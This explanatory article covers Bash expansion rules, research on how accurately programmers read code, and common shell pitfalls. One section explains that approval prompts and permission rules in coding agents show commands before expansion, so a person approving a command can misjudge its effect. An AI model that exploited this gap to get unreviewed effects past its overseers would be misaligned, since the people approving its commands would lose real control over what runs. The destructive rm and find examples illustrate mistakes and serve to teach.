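# How Accurately Programmers Read Dense Shell Commands

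## What does a shell do to a command before running it?

A shell is a program that reads lines of text as commands and starts other programs to carry them out. Programmers use shells to copy and delete files, install software, search logs and run tests. They type commands one at a time at a terminal or save them in a script, a file of commands that the shell runs in order. The examples below use Bash. *Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) dates it to 1988, when Brian Fox wrote it for the GNU free-software project, and describes it as the standard shell of many Linux distributions.

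Before running a command, a shell mostly edits its text, whereas most programming languages work out the value of an expression from the values of its parts. The *Bash Reference Manual* (Ramey and Fox, 2026) calls a shell "simply a macro processor that executes commands", a macro processor being software that replaces short pieces of text with longer ones. Bash puts the values of variables, the names of files and the output of other commands into the line, then runs the result. To predict what a line will do, a reader has to make these replacements in their head. That skill has long mattered to people who write and maintain scripts, and it now also matters to people who supervise AI coding agents, programs in which a language model proposes shell commands and a person allows or refuses them.

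### The arguments a program receives

A program on Linux or macOS receives a list of strings, called its arguments, when it starts. Argument 0 is normally the program's own name, and the rest specify what it should work on and how. The shell builds this list from the typed line and does not pass the line itself to the program.

The shell splits a command into arguments at unquoted spaces and does not pass those spaces to the program. *Shell Command Line Quoting Mechanisms* (Allen, 2019), a set of course notes, shows this with `echo`, which prints its arguments. Whether a user types one space or ten between the letters in `echo a b c`, `echo` receives three one-character arguments and prints `a b c`. The command `touch`, which creates empty files, would create three files from the same arguments.

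A program therefore receives no information about how an argument was produced. A file name that the user typed arrives in the same form as one that the shell found in a folder. Bash also treats options as ordinary words. In `grep -h`, only `grep`, a program that searches files for lines containing a given text, interprets the `-h`.

### From line to commands

Ramey and Fox divide the shell's work into seven steps. Bash reads the input, breaks it into words and operators, parses these into commands, performs expansions, sets up redirections, executes the command, and then usually waits for it to finish. Expansion replaces variables, patterns and embedded commands with their values.

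In the second step, Bash splits the command into words at spaces, tabs, newlines and the characters `|`, `&`, `;`, `(`, `)`, `<` and `>`, unless they are quoted. It also replaces aliases, which are user-defined abbreviations. A run of words up to the next control operator, such as `|` or `;`, forms a simple command, and its first word usually names the program.

Bash divides a line into commands before it expands any variables, so a semicolon in a variable's value is treated as ordinary text and does not start a new command. Spaces in a value can still split it into separate words, as the word-splitting step below shows.

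Several kinds of operator join commands or connect them to files:

- **Pipeline.** The symbol `|` makes the output of one command the input of the next. Bash runs each command of a pipeline in a separate process.
- **Redirection.** The symbol `>` sends a command's output to a file. If the file does not exist, Bash creates it, and if it does exist, Bash normally empties it first. The symbol `>>` adds to the end of the file instead, and `<` takes input from a file. Programs have a second output channel, standard error, mainly for error messages. A plain `>` leaves that channel alone, while `2>` redirects it.
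- **Chained operators.** In `first ; second`, Bash runs the second command after the first whatever happened. In `first && second`, it runs the second only if the first succeeded, and in `first || second`, only if the first failed.

Every command returns an exit status when it finishes, a number from 0 to 255. Zero means success and anything else means failure. Bash sets the status to 127 when it cannot find the command. Unless the `pipefail` option is on, a pipeline takes the exit status of its last command, so a failure earlier in the pipeline can go unnoticed.

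### The order of expansion

Bash performs the expansions within each command in a fixed order. The examples in the table use the home folder `/home/ana`, a variable `dir` with the value `logs`, a variable `x` with the value `a b`, and a folder that contains `one.txt` and `two.txt`.

| Step | What Bash does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brace expansion | Writes out each alternative in a list | `a{d,c,b}e` | `ade ace abe` |
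| 2. Tilde expansion | Replaces `~` with a home folder | `~/notes` | `/home/ana/notes` |
| 2. Variable expansion | Replaces a variable with its value | `$dir` | `logs` |
| 2. Arithmetic expansion | Replaces a sum with its result | `$((2+3))` | `5` |
| 2. Command substitution | Runs a command and inserts its output | `$(echo hi)` | `hi` |
| 3. Word splitting | Cuts an unquoted expanded value at spaces, tabs and newlines | `$x`, now `a b` | two arguments, `a` and `b` |
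| 4. Globbing | Replaces a wildcard pattern with matching file names | `*.txt` | `one.txt two.txt` |
| 5. Quote removal | Deletes the quotes that the user typed | `"hi"` | `hi` |

Bash performs the four expansions numbered 2 as one group, from left to right. Unlike the others, command substitution runs an embedded command while Bash is still preparing the outer one.

The order in which a shell performs expansions can change the result. Greenberg and Blatt (2019) give an example in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*. The command `echo ~root` prints the home folder of the user `root`, but if the variable `usr` holds the word `root`, `echo ~$usr` prints `~root`. When Bash processes the tilde, the text after it is still `$usr`, which is not a login name, so Bash leaves the tilde in place. It then fills in the variable and does not process the tilde again.

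Bash applies word splitting only to text produced by a variable, a command substitution or an arithmetic expansion, and only outside double quotes. It does not split words that the user typed literally, because it has already separated them. Bash splits the text at the characters in a special variable, `IFS`, which by default holds the space, the tab and the newline.

Globbing comes next. Bash scans every word for patterns, including words that splitting has just produced. An asterisk matches any string of characters, a question mark matches any one character, and square brackets match one character from a set. Bash replaces the pattern with a sorted list of matching file names. By default, `*` skips names that begin with a dot, which Unix-like systems treat as hidden. If nothing matches, Bash passes the pattern unchanged to the program, as if it were a file name, unless an option is set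 that makes Bash drop the pattern or refuse to run the command.

According to the GNU Project's *Shell Expansions* page, only brace expansion, word splitting and globbing can turn one word into several, with a few exceptions, chiefly `"$@"`, which stands for all the arguments passed to a script. These are the places where the number of arguments can differ from the number of words a reader sees on the screen.

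The number of arguments can also go down. An unset variable normally expands to nothing, and Bash reports no error. If the variable is unquoted and makes up a whole word, that word disappears from the argument list. If it is only part of a word, the rest of the word stays, so `$dir/old` becomes `/old`. An unset variable alone inside double quotes becomes an empty string, which the program still receives as an argument. The writer can make Bash stricter, for example with `${dir:?}`, which stops the command with an error message if `dir` is unset or empty.

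These are Bash's rules. POSIX, the standard that most Unix shells follow to some degree, has a similar sequence without the brace step. Greenberg and Blatt count seven components in four stages, and they find 70 places relevant to the shell where a behavior is labeled "unspecified" in the standard. Dong and colleagues write that the order becomes hard to follow once several expansions combine. This is plausible given the number of rules, but it is the opinion of specialists. They did not ask anyone to predict what a line would do.

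### What quotes switch off

Quoting tells Bash to treat special characters as ordinary text. There are three common forms, and they differ in strength.

The shell treats every character between single quotes literally, including dollar signs, asterisks, semicolons and spaces. The only character that cannot appear between them is another single quote.

Double quotes prevent word splitting, globbing, brace expansion and tilde expansion, and they stop characters such as `;` and `|` from acting as operators. The shell still expands variables, command substitutions and arithmetic inside double quotes, because the dollar sign and the older backquote form of command substitution keep their meaning. A backslash still escapes a few characters, including the dollar sign and the double quote itself. At an interactive terminal, Bash can also use the exclamation mark to recall earlier commands.

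A backslash outside quotes protects only the character after it. (At the end of a line it has a different job, and joins that line to the next.)

Greenberg and Blatt show the effect of double quotes using a folder containing files named `a`, `b` and `c`, and a variable `x` set to `a b`. The command `ls` lists files. The first two rows below are their example, and the third applies the rule for single quotes.

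| Typed | Arguments after `ls` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `ls $x` | two: `a` and `b` | lists both files |
| `ls "$x"` | one: `a b`, with the space | reports that no such file exists |
| `ls '$x'` | one: a dollar sign and the letter x | reports that no such file exists |

Only unquoted spaces and operators mark where an argument begins and ends. Quotes do not, so a quoted piece may sit in the middle of a word. Allen gives the example of `My" "Documents`, which produces the same single argument as `"My Documents"`. In both cases Bash deletes the quotes in the last step. It deletes only quotes that were in the original line, so quotation marks from a variable's value reach the program as ordinary characters.

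### One line, step by step

The following line counts repeated error messages in a set of log files:

```
grep -h error $dir/*.log | sort | uniq -c > counts.txt
```

Suppose the variable `dir` has the value `logs` and no aliases are active. The working directory, where the command runs, contains a folder named `logs` but no file named `counts.txt`. `logs` contains four files: `api.log`, `web.log`, `notes.txt` and the hidden file `.old.log`.

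1. **Words and operators.** Bash cuts the line into eight words and three operators. The text `$dir/*.log` is one word at this point.
2. **Commands.** The two `|` symbols make a pipeline of three simple commands. The redirection belongs to the last of them, `uniq -c`.
3. **Brace expansion.** The line has no braces, and nothing changes.
4. **Tilde, variable, arithmetic and command substitution.** Only a variable is present. Bash replaces `$dir` with `logs`, and the word becomes `logs/*.log`.
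5. **Word splitting.** The value `logs` contains no space, tab or newline, so the word stays whole.
6. **Globbing.** Bash looks in the folder `logs` and replaces the pattern with two names, `logs/api.log` and `logs/web.log`. The file `notes.txt` does not fit the pattern, and `*` skips `.old.log` because of its leading dot.
7. **Quote removal.** The line has no quotes.
8. **Redirection.** Bash creates `counts.txt`, connects the output of `uniq` to it, and removes both `>` and `counts.txt` from the argument list.
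9. **Execution.** Bash finds the three programs and starts each with its own arguments.

| Program | Argument 0 | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Argument 3 | Argument 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` | `grep` | `-h` | `error` | `logs/api.log` | `logs/web.log` |
| `sort` | `sort` | | | | |
| `uniq` | `uniq` | `-c` | | | |

The shell has removed the dollar sign, the asterisk, the pipeline symbols and the name `counts.txt`. `grep` prints every line containing "error" from both files. The `-h` option keeps it from putting the file's name in front of each line, which would make identical messages from different files look different. `sort` then brings identical lines together, and `uniq -c` prints each distinct line once with a count. If the line "error: timeout" occurs twice in `api.log` and once in `web.log`, it appears in `counts.txt` with a count of 3.

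The same command can behave differently on another machine or another day. If the folder contained a third log file, `grep` would receive a sixth argument. If `dir` were unset, the word would become `/*.log`, a pattern for files in the root directory. Most machines have no log files there, so Bash would pass the pattern on unchanged, `grep` would print an error that the file does not exist, and `counts.txt` would be empty. The exit status of the whole line would still be zero because `uniq` had succeeded.

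With a command that only searches, such a slip costs little. The same rules apply to commands that delete.

### What an approval prompt displays

An approval prompt is an agent's request for a person to allow or refuse an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows one for many shell commands when it runs in Manual mode. Anthropic's documentation reproduces the prompt for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The prompt is titled "Bash command" and shows a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command and the line "This command requires approval". The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands of that form, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode is the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic, and it decides most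 of these prompts.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation, the request that Codex sends to the editor or other program displaying the question can include the command, the working directory, a reason and some details about permissions. The request has no field for the values of variables or the files that a pattern matches.

A person who had to approve the `grep` line would therefore see `$dir/*.log`. Codex might also show the folder in which the command will run, but the person would have to look up the value of `dir` and the contents of `logs` separately.

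Automatic permission rules also mostly check the command's text before the shell expands it. Claude Code compares its rules with the command as the model wrote it, and Anthropic warns that a rule meant to limit web addresses can miss an address stored in a variable. Claude Code does account for expansion in a few cases. It normally runs `find`, which searches for files, without asking, but in Manual mode it asks if the command contains an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard could expand to an option such as `-delete`.

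Readers also can't always tell what a variable holds from earlier commands. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, and Anthropic notes that environment variables do not persist between commands, although a change of working directory can. If the agent sets `dir=logs` in one approved command and proposes the `grep` line in the next, Bash will expand `$dir` to nothing unless the surrounding environment also defines `dir`. The approval prompt will look the same as if `dir` still held `logs`.

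## Has anyone measured how accurately programmers read shell commands?

Direct measurements are scarce. In *ShellVis* (September 2026), Horowitz and Heer report that they found no formal studies focused on the difficulties of shell scripting. They support the claim that scripts are hard with the opinions of other specialists, including a 2021 panel of shell researchers who called scripts "hard even for experts". Many people share that opinion, but it does not include a measured error rate.

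Most of the available evidence is about related skills. Around 1990 a group of psychologists, several of them at the University of Colorado, tested how well Unix users write commands. Horowitz and Heer watched seven programmers work with short scripts. Other researchers have measured how often programmers get the output of small pieces of C wrong. These studies suggest which parts of a shell line are likely to cause trouble, but they don't show how often an experienced programmer reads a dense line correctly.

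### Predicting, checking and writing

The command `rm -rf "users/$LINE"` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. An experimenter could test whether programmers can predict its effect by telling them the value of `LINE`, listing the existing folders, and asking which ones will be gone afterward. The experimenter could test whether they can spot an error by explaining what the command's author wanted and asking whether the command does it. A third test could give programmers only the goal and ask them to write a command. Someone who approves an agent's command has to predict its effect and compare that with what they wanted, but doesn't have to be able to write it.

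*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) sorts code-reading tasks by the understanding they require. A reader can work out what a program prints by tracing it one instruction at a time, without grasping what the program is for. Feitelson calls this interpretation, and reserves "comprehension" for the ability to explain what the code does in abstract terms. Spotting an error can require either. A programmer may find a syntax error by scanning the page, but has to know what the code should do to notice that something is missing.

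Many shell errors are omissions, such as missing quotes or a missing check that a variable has a value. So a reader could understand every symbol on a line and still overlook the problem.

Predictions are the easiest of these tasks to score because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. But a shell command's effect can depend on more than its text. The effect of the `grep` line in the previous section depended on the value of `dir` and the contents of a folder. A fair test would have to give readers this information, because many questions would have no single right answer without it. That would make the test easier than real life, where readers have to look these things up or guess.

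Experimenters can also measure how long a reader takes, but speed and accuracy don't always go together. Feitelson describes an experiment by Ajami and colleagues with `for` loops, which repeat an instruction a set number of times. Readers took slightly longer over loops that counted down than over ordinary ones, and they made more mistakes with loops that started or ended at an unusual value. The suggested explanation is that time reflects difficulty while errors reflect surprise. If so, the shell lines people misread may not be the ones they find hard.

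### Unix users writing commands

*Expertise in a Computer Operating System* (Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky, 1990) compared Unix users with different amounts of experience. *Action Planning* (Doane, Kintsch and Polson, 1989) gives more detail on the part of that research in which people wrote commands. The novices had used Unix for 8 months on average, the intermediates for 2 years and the experts for 5 years. Each person read a goal in plain English and had to write the legal command that achieved it with the fewest keystrokes.

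There were three types of task:

- **Single.** One command was enough. An example is displaying the names of the files in the current directory, which takes `ls`.
- **Multiple.** The user needed several commands that had nothing to do with each other. One task was to display those file names, sort file x onto the screen, and display the first ten lines of file y.
- **Composite.** The user had to join commands with pipes or other redirection symbols so that they worked on each other's output. One task was to display the first ten file names in alphabetical order.

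A user could solve that composite task with `ls | sort | head`, where `head` prints the first ten lines it receives. The researchers made the composite tasks the same length as the multiple tasks, so the main difference was that the parts of a composite task depended on each other. A user who could do the multiple tasks but not the composite ones probably knew the commands but had trouble combining them.

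Novices and intermediates could write the single and multiple commands, but only the experts could write the composites. Everyone had taken a course that taught pipes and redirection and required them for homework. Doane and colleagues concluded that people can use these features reliably only after extensive experience. In *Design Issues for Graphical UNIX User Interfaces*, Doane, Polson and Kintsch wrote that users need more than five years before they begin to compose new, complex commands fluently. The group averages don't support such an exact threshold, because the intermediates averaged two years of experience and the experts five, and the skill could have appeared at any point in between.

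Years of use are also an imperfect measure of skill. The 1990 study followed some users over time, and most of them improved, learning simple commands before complex ones. But expertise could decline, depending on how people used the system. The "experts" may also have been advanced students, since the thirty participants in a related paper, *Unix system mental models and Unix system expertise* (Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky, 1989), were computer science and engineering majors.

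The scoring was also strict. The researchers asked for the shortest command, so a user who reached the goal by saving an intermediate result in a temporary file could still miss the target answer. "Could not write composites" therefore partly means that users did not find the most compact form. A programmer who prefers the longer form may still understand the shorter one.

The 1990 study also tested whether users could comprehend commands, and those scores would be the most relevant ones here. However, the abstract gives no separate result for comprehension, and it identifies writing composites as the only task that experts alone could do. The group's conference papers from 1989 and 1991 also report only the writing results, so the well-known finding about pipes is about writing commands rather than reading them.

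### Which kind of help the writers needed

Doane, Kintsch and Polson built a computer simulation of a Unix user to find out why composites were so hard. They gave it 88 facts about Unix, enough for 29 of the tasks. The simulation needed only the basic commands and their syntax for the single and multiple tasks. For the composites, it also needed facts about how to order the commands and which ones can pass their output to another command or accept input from one.

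A reader also needs to know whether a command reads piped input. For example, `cat old.txt | rm` deletes nothing, although it looks as if it would delete the files listed in `old.txt`. `rm` takes file names only from its arguments and ignores what arrives through the pipe.

In a second paper, *Action Planning*, Doane, McNamara and colleagues (1991) tested people again, this time giving them help. They paid 22 computer science and electrical engineering students, with six months to six years of Unix experience, to solve 21 composite problems in a two-hour session. The problems used ten utilities and four redirection symbols. After a wrong answer, the student received a card naming the type of error, saw a help prompt on the screen, and tried again. The nine prompts always came in the same order, and the last one gave the answer.

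One problem was to format the text in the file ATT2 and store the result in ATT1. The correct answer was `nroff -ms ATT2>ATT1`. The table shows which prompts made a difference in the first four problems, the only ones the paper gives results for.

| Prompt | Information in the prompt | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | The exact command and the exact redirection symbol | Mainly novices and intermediates |
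| 3 | A general statement that some symbol redirects output to a file | Experts |
| 5 | A reminder of all the parts, without their order | Experts |
| 6 and 8 | The order of the parts | Novices and intermediates |

Less experienced students often failed even when they could see every part of the command, but they improved when they learned the order. Learning the order helped experts almost not at all. The authors had the impression that experts who were still stuck had usually reversed or forgotten one command.

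Judging by the paper's statistics, the groups were small, with ten novices, eight intermediates and only four experts. The overall difference between the groups' knowledge scores fell just short of statistical significance. Doane, Sohn and Adams (1994), in *Learning from Instruction*, later simulated six of the 22 students, two from each group, on the problems that required the most new knowledge. The two novices reached a perfect score only at the ninth prompt, when they saw the answer. Sohn and Doane (1997), in *Cognitive Constraints on Computer Problem-Solving Skills*, again used help prompts with people writing complex Unix commands.

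A reader can see the commands, the symbols and their order, which these students lacked. Reading a pipeline should therefore be easier than writing one, so the results don't show that someone with two years of experience would misread `ls | sort | head`.

To write a composite, a user has to remember what each command has produced and where it went. Doane and colleagues found that less experienced students deleted and replaced many more symbols as they typed, but did so much less after learning the order of the parts. The researchers took this as a sign that ordering the parts had overloaded the students' working memory. People reading a long pipeline may have the same difficulty, since they also have to keep track of intermediate results, but the experiment didn't test that. It also left out much of what makes a shell line dense. The researchers describe problems built from utilities and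 redirection symbols, and they don't mention variables or wildcards as a source of difficulty.

### Seven programmers and a script that deletes too much

Horowitz and Heer came closer to studying how people read real shell code. They built ShellVis, a tool that runs a Bash script on a simulated copy of the user's files and shows what each line did. Seven programmers with 1 to 20 years of shell experience tried it on four tasks, in sessions of one to two hours. They could search the web but not use an AI assistant.

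Two of the tasks involved reading code that someone else had written. In one, participants had to explain a pipeline of five commands. It took a log file, kept the lines that ended in "Sandbox restriction", extracted the requestor's name from each one with a regular expression (a compact pattern that describes a set of texts), and counted how often each name occurred. One participant said of this kind of pattern, "I think I kind of know what that regex does, but I'm not sure".

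In the other task, a web service had to delete the folders of users who had closed their accounts. Their names were in a file called `users-to-delete.txt`. The participants received the following script, with the explanation that a code assistant had generated it, and had to say whether it was correct:

```
cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do
  rm -rf "users/$LINE"
done
```

The loop reads the file one line at a time into the variable `LINE`. If the line is `ana`, the script deletes `users/ana`. But the file contained a blank line. When the loop reached it, `LINE` was empty, so `rm` received `users/` as its argument and deleted the folder that held every user's files.

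This is an error of omission: the script doesn't check for empty lines. The quotes are in the right place and the loop does what it appears to do. To catch the error, someone who read only the script would have to imagine a blank line in a file they couldn't see. A person answering an agent's approval prompt can be in the same position.

Horowitz and Heer write that participants discovered the blank line, but they don't report how many noticed it from the text alone. All seven participants had the tool, which could show them the damage in the simulated copy. The study had no comparison group without the tool, and nobody scored the answers for accuracy. All seven gave the line-by-line feedback the highest possible rating for helpfulness, so they liked seeing the effects, but the study didn't measure how well they would have managed without them.

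The paper acknowledges other limits. The participants were all men between 28 and 42, recruited through social media and probably sympathetic to the project. The tasks were simple and designed to suit the tool.

The interviews contain some indirect evidence about reading. Before they saw ShellVis, most participants complained about remembering how to write things, and only one mentioned difficulty seeing what a script was doing. But three of them said that they put `echo` in front of dangerous commands to preview them. With `echo rm -rf "users/$LINE"`, Bash expands the variable and prints the resulting words without deleting anything. Another participant wanted ShellVis to show each command with its values filled in. These experienced users would rather let the shell do the expansion than do it in their heads, perhaps because they have misread commands before, or because checking takes little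 effort and a mistake can do serious damage. One of them had seen files disappear and called himself "extremely paranoid".

### Regular expressions

Regular expressions are common in shell pipelines, where programs such as `grep` and `sed` use them to select and change text. As in dense shell commands, a single character can change the meaning of the whole expression.

Wang, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs*, studied 356 bugs that developers had fixed in projects run by Apache, Mozilla, Facebook and Google. Regular expressions that behaved incorrectly caused 165 of them (46%). Of these patterns, 102 rejected text they should have accepted, and 36 accepted text they should have rejected. Developers evidently make patterns too narrow more often than too broad, or they notice narrow patterns sooner because something visibly stops working.

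These numbers cover writing mistakes that somebody later caught. They can't give a rate of misreading, because nobody counted the patterns people read correctly. The projects were also written mainly in Java, JavaScript and Python, where a pattern that is too broad may let a bad web address through. The same mistake in a shell pipeline that feeds a delete command could remove the wrong files.

Shell users have the added difficulty of switching between two pattern languages on the same line. In a file name pattern, `log*` matches any name that starts with "log". In a regular expression, the asterisk means "zero or more of the preceding character", so `log*` also matches "lo". A reader who knows both rules still has to remember which program will interpret the pattern.

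### Small pieces of C

The most useful figures on reading accuracy are for the programming language C. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (2017), Gopstein and colleagues looked for "atoms of confusion", tiny code patterns that often make programmers misjudge the output, although a plainer version with the same effect does not. One example is the number `013`, which equals 11 in C because a leading zero means the number is in base 8. Writing `11` instead avoids the confusion.

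The researchers tested 19 candidate patterns using 63 pairs of snippets, each with a confusing and a plain version. The snippets averaged four lines. Each of 73 participants read 84 snippets and wrote down what they thought the program would print. For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more mistakes with the confusing version. In a second experiment, 43 people read longer programs and again made more errors with the confusing versions. According to *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), the 73 participants were students, so the main experiment provides little evidence about experienced programmers.

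In a smaller follow-up, *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues asked five students and nine professional C++ programmers to read eight snippets each and explain their reasoning aloud. Six of each person's snippets contained a pattern that the researchers had confirmed or suspected to be confusing, and two were plain. The professionals had been programming for between 5 and 39 years.

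| Readers | Confusing snippets read | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 students | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| 9 professionals | 54 | 3 | 6% |

Nobody made a mistake on the 28 plain snippets. The professionals did well even on the confusing ones, though three mistakes by two people are too few to establish an error rate. The conditions also favored accuracy, because the participants knew they were being tested, worked through one snippet at a time, and had to explain their reasoning.

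Three of the 17 wrong answers involved a condition like `++V1 || ++V2`, which adds one to the first variable and then, only if the result counts as false, adds one to the second. Two students got this wrong, and so did a professional with 39 years of experience, who had the rule backward. The shell's `||` also decides whether the next part runs, but it does so based on an exit status. On another snippet, the same professional worked out both variables correctly but reported them in the wrong order, which looks like a lapse of attention rather than a gap in his knowledge of the language.

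A correct answer didn't always mean the reader understood the code. One professional answered all eight questions correctly while believing that `&&` and `||` have equal priority in C. `&&` has higher priority, but the snippet gave the same result either way. He also struggled to work out the remainder when 10 is divided by 3, but he only needed to know that it wasn't zero. Gopstein and colleagues conclude that experiments that score only the output may underestimate how much people misunderstand.

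In Bash, the two operators do have equal priority, so a programmer who applies the C rule to a shell line can misread it. The researchers saw this kind of transfer between languages in their study, when a student used what he believed about Python to decide what `013` meant in C. Such transfer could plausibly cause errors with the shell, which many programmers use only occasionally alongside another language. Several ShellVis participants said they didn't write scripts often enough to remember the details.

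The confusing C patterns are common in real code, appearing on average once every 23 lines in 14 large C and C++ projects, according to *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018). But a pattern that confuses readers in one language may not do so in another. When researchers translated 14 of the patterns into Java, which borrowed much of its syntax from C, only 7 led students to make significantly more mistakes. Students judged 10 of the 14 to be more confusing or less readable than the plain version, so their impressions didn't exactly match their errors. Bash differs from C much more than Java does, so its confusing patterns would need their own tests.

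The 6% figure could be too high for the shell because the researchers chose snippets they expected to confuse people, and plenty of shell commands are as simple as `ls`. It could be too low because they excluded code whose result could vary from run to run or depended on knowing how other software behaves, both of which are true of shell commands. The C readers in these experiments had all the information they needed on the page, which shell readers often don't. For dense commands that depend on unseen files and values, 6% is more likely to be too low, at least when the reader doesn't look them up.

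Variable names can add to the problem. Feitelson describes a study he and Avidan ran with six functions from real software libraries, in which some readers saw the original names and others saw only letters such as `a` and `b`. For three of the functions, the original names didn't help people understand the code any faster, and all the mistakes came from people who had seen those names, because the names were misleading. Someone reading C can often check a name against the line that sets the variable, but someone reading a single shell command may have only the name. For example, `rm -rf "$build_dir"` deletes whatever folder `build_dir` refers to, even if it isn't a build folder.

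## How do variables, spaces and wildcards mislead a reader?

Misleading names cause trouble in any programming language, but in a shell, variables and wildcards can also change how many arguments a program receives, depending on values and files that the line doesn't show. Greg's Wiki's *Bash Pitfalls*, a public list of common errors, has 65 entries. According to an older introduction to the list, quoted in *BashPitfalls* (jpluimers, 2015), unquoted expansions caused "the vast majority of pitfalls".

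Lists like this record mistakes people make when writing commands, so the misreadings below are inferences. A reader who shares the writer's mistaken belief would presumably think the same line is correct.

### Values that contain spaces

If the variable `dir` holds `My Files`, the command `rm -r $dir/old` receives two targets, `My` and `Files/old`, because Bash splits the unquoted value at its space. The command deletes whichever of them exist and leaves `My Files/old` alone. A reader would probably expect it to delete `My Files/old`, which requires quotes: `rm -r "$dir/old"`.

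Sometimes the mistake is obvious as soon as the command runs. In an example from Greg's Wiki, someone tries to copy a song with `cp $file $target`, where `file` holds `01 - Don't Eat the Yellow Snow.mp3` and `target` holds `/mnt/usb`. The line appears to name one file and one destination, but `cp` receives eight arguments and reports that there is no file called `01`. `rm -rf` might print no error, because `-f` suppresses errors about missing files.

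*Shell Mistakes*, a guide to the Bourne shell, from which Bash descends, gives a less obvious example. A folder contains one file, named `a file with spaces in the name`, and the user runs `for x in *; do ls $x; done`. Bash expands `*` after word splitting, so the loop stores the whole name in `x`. Bash then splits the name when it expands the unquoted `$x`, and `ls` prints seven errors, one for each word. Quoting the variable as `"$x"` keeps the name whole, and `ls` lists the file.

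Some ShellVis participants previewed commands with `echo`, which can't reveal this error because it puts a single space between its arguments. Both `echo rm -r $dir/old` and `echo rm -r "$dir/old"` print `rm -r My Files/old`. Greg's Wiki's *Word Splitting* uses a helper called `args`, which counts the arguments and prints each in angle brackets. For the unquoted command, it would print `4 args: <rm> <-r> <My> <Files/old>`.

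The value of an unquoted variable can also act as a wildcard. Greg's Wiki has a script that stores the message "Please enter a file name of the form *.zip" in `msg` and prints it with `echo $msg`. In a folder with two zip files, the user sees "Please enter a file name of the form freenfss.zip lw35nfss.zip". Someone looking for the bug might think the variable holds the wrong text, although its value is correct. Quoting the variable, as in `echo "$msg"`, fixes the bug.

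### Empty variables

The line `[ -n $x ]` succeeds even when `x` is empty, although it looks like a test of whether `x` has a value. The opening bracket is a command whose behavior depends partly on how many arguments it receives. When `x` is empty, the shell removes the unquoted `$x`, leaving `-n` as the only argument before the closing bracket. With one argument, the command checks only whether that argument is a non-empty string, and `-n` is.

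| Value of `x` | Arguments after `[` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| empty | `-n` and `]` | true, because the text `-n` is not empty |
| `a` | `-n`, `a` and `]` | true |
| `a b` | `-n`, `a`, `b` and `]` | an error message |

The test therefore succeeds when `x` is empty, which is when it should fail. Both `[ -n "$x" ]` and Bash's double-bracket form, `[[ -n $x ]]`, work correctly. The opposite test, `[ -z $x ]`, checks whether `x` is empty. It gives the right answer for an empty value by luck, because the text `-z` isn't empty either. A programmer who has seen that version work could easily believe the quotes are optional.

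Quotes don't help when an empty variable is part of a path. If `dir` is empty, `rm -r "$dir/old"` still targets `/old`. `rm -rf "$dir/"*` is worse, because the pattern becomes `/*` and matches nearly everything on the machine. A script in Steam, the game store, deleted users' files this way. Writing `${dir:?}` instead of `$dir` prevents both accidents.

A variable can also be empty because Bash reads a longer name than the writer intended. Suppose `name` holds `report`, and someone writes `cp report.txt "$name_backup.txt"` to make a copy called `report_backup.txt`. Underscores are legal in variable names, so Bash looks for a variable called `name_backup`. If none exists, `cp` receives `.txt` as its destination and creates a hidden file with that name. Writing `"${name}_backup.txt"` prevents this because the braces mark where the variable name ends.

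### Patterns that the shell expands first

The program `find` searches a folder and all its subfolders, and it can match wildcards itself. But when someone runs `find . -name *.mp3`, Bash first tries to expand `*.mp3` using only the file names in the current folder. A reader will probably take the command to mean "find every MP3 file from here down".

| MP3 files in the current folder | Arguments after `find` | Result |
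|---|---|---|
| none | `.`, `-name`, `*.mp3` | finds every MP3 file in the subfolders, as intended |
| `a.mp3` | `.`, `-name`, `a.mp3` | finds only files named `a.mp3` |
| `a.mp3` and `b.mp3` | `.`, `-name`, `a.mp3`, `b.mp3` | normally stops with an error |

The middle case is the most dangerous because nothing appears to go wrong. Suppose someone wants to delete everything except MP3 files and writes `find . -type f ! -name *.mp3 -delete`. If the current folder contains only `a.mp3`, the command also deletes every MP3 file in the subfolders that has a different name. Quoting the pattern, as in `find . -type f ! -name '*.mp3' -delete`, prevents this because `find` then receives the pattern itself.

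Greg's Wiki gives a similar example with `tr`, which replaces characters. People write `tr [A-Z] [a-z]` to turn capitals into lowercase letters, and it usually works. But the shell treats both arguments as file name patterns. If the folder contains a file called `q`, the shell can replace the second argument with `q`, and `tr` will turn every capital letter into a q. The command may run correctly for years until someone creates a file with a one-letter name. Writing `tr '[:upper:]' '[:lower:]'` avoids the problem.

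`sudo ls /foo/*` fails when only the administrator can read `/foo`, although it looks as if it should work because `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights. The user's own shell tries to expand the pattern before `sudo` runs, and it can't read the folder. `ls` then receives the literal text `/foo/*` and reports that no such file exists. With `sudo sh -c 'ls /foo/*'`, a shell with administrator rights expands the pattern.

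### Patterns that match nothing, or the wrong things

By default, Bash keeps a pattern that has no matches as text, though a reader might expect it to disappear. A loop that begins `for file in ./*.mp3` therefore runs once in a folder without MP3 files, with `file` set to the text `./*.mp3`. Greg's Wiki recommends checking inside the loop that the file exists.

`touch *.log` updates the dates of all log files in the folder, but if there are none, the shell by default leaves the pattern unchanged and `touch` creates a file literally named `*.log`. Someone who later tries to remove that file with `rm *.log` will delete every log in the folder. The quoted form, `rm '*.log'`, deletes only that file.

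GNU's *Filename Expansion*, a page of the Bash manual, names the options that change this default, `nullglob` and `failglob`. With `nullglob`, an `ls *.mp3` that matches nothing becomes plain `ls` and lists the whole folder. With `failglob`, the command stops with an error. A blog post at Gentoo, a Linux distribution, favors `failglob` because it exposes mistakes early, but notes that `failglob` can't help if the pattern accidentally matches something.

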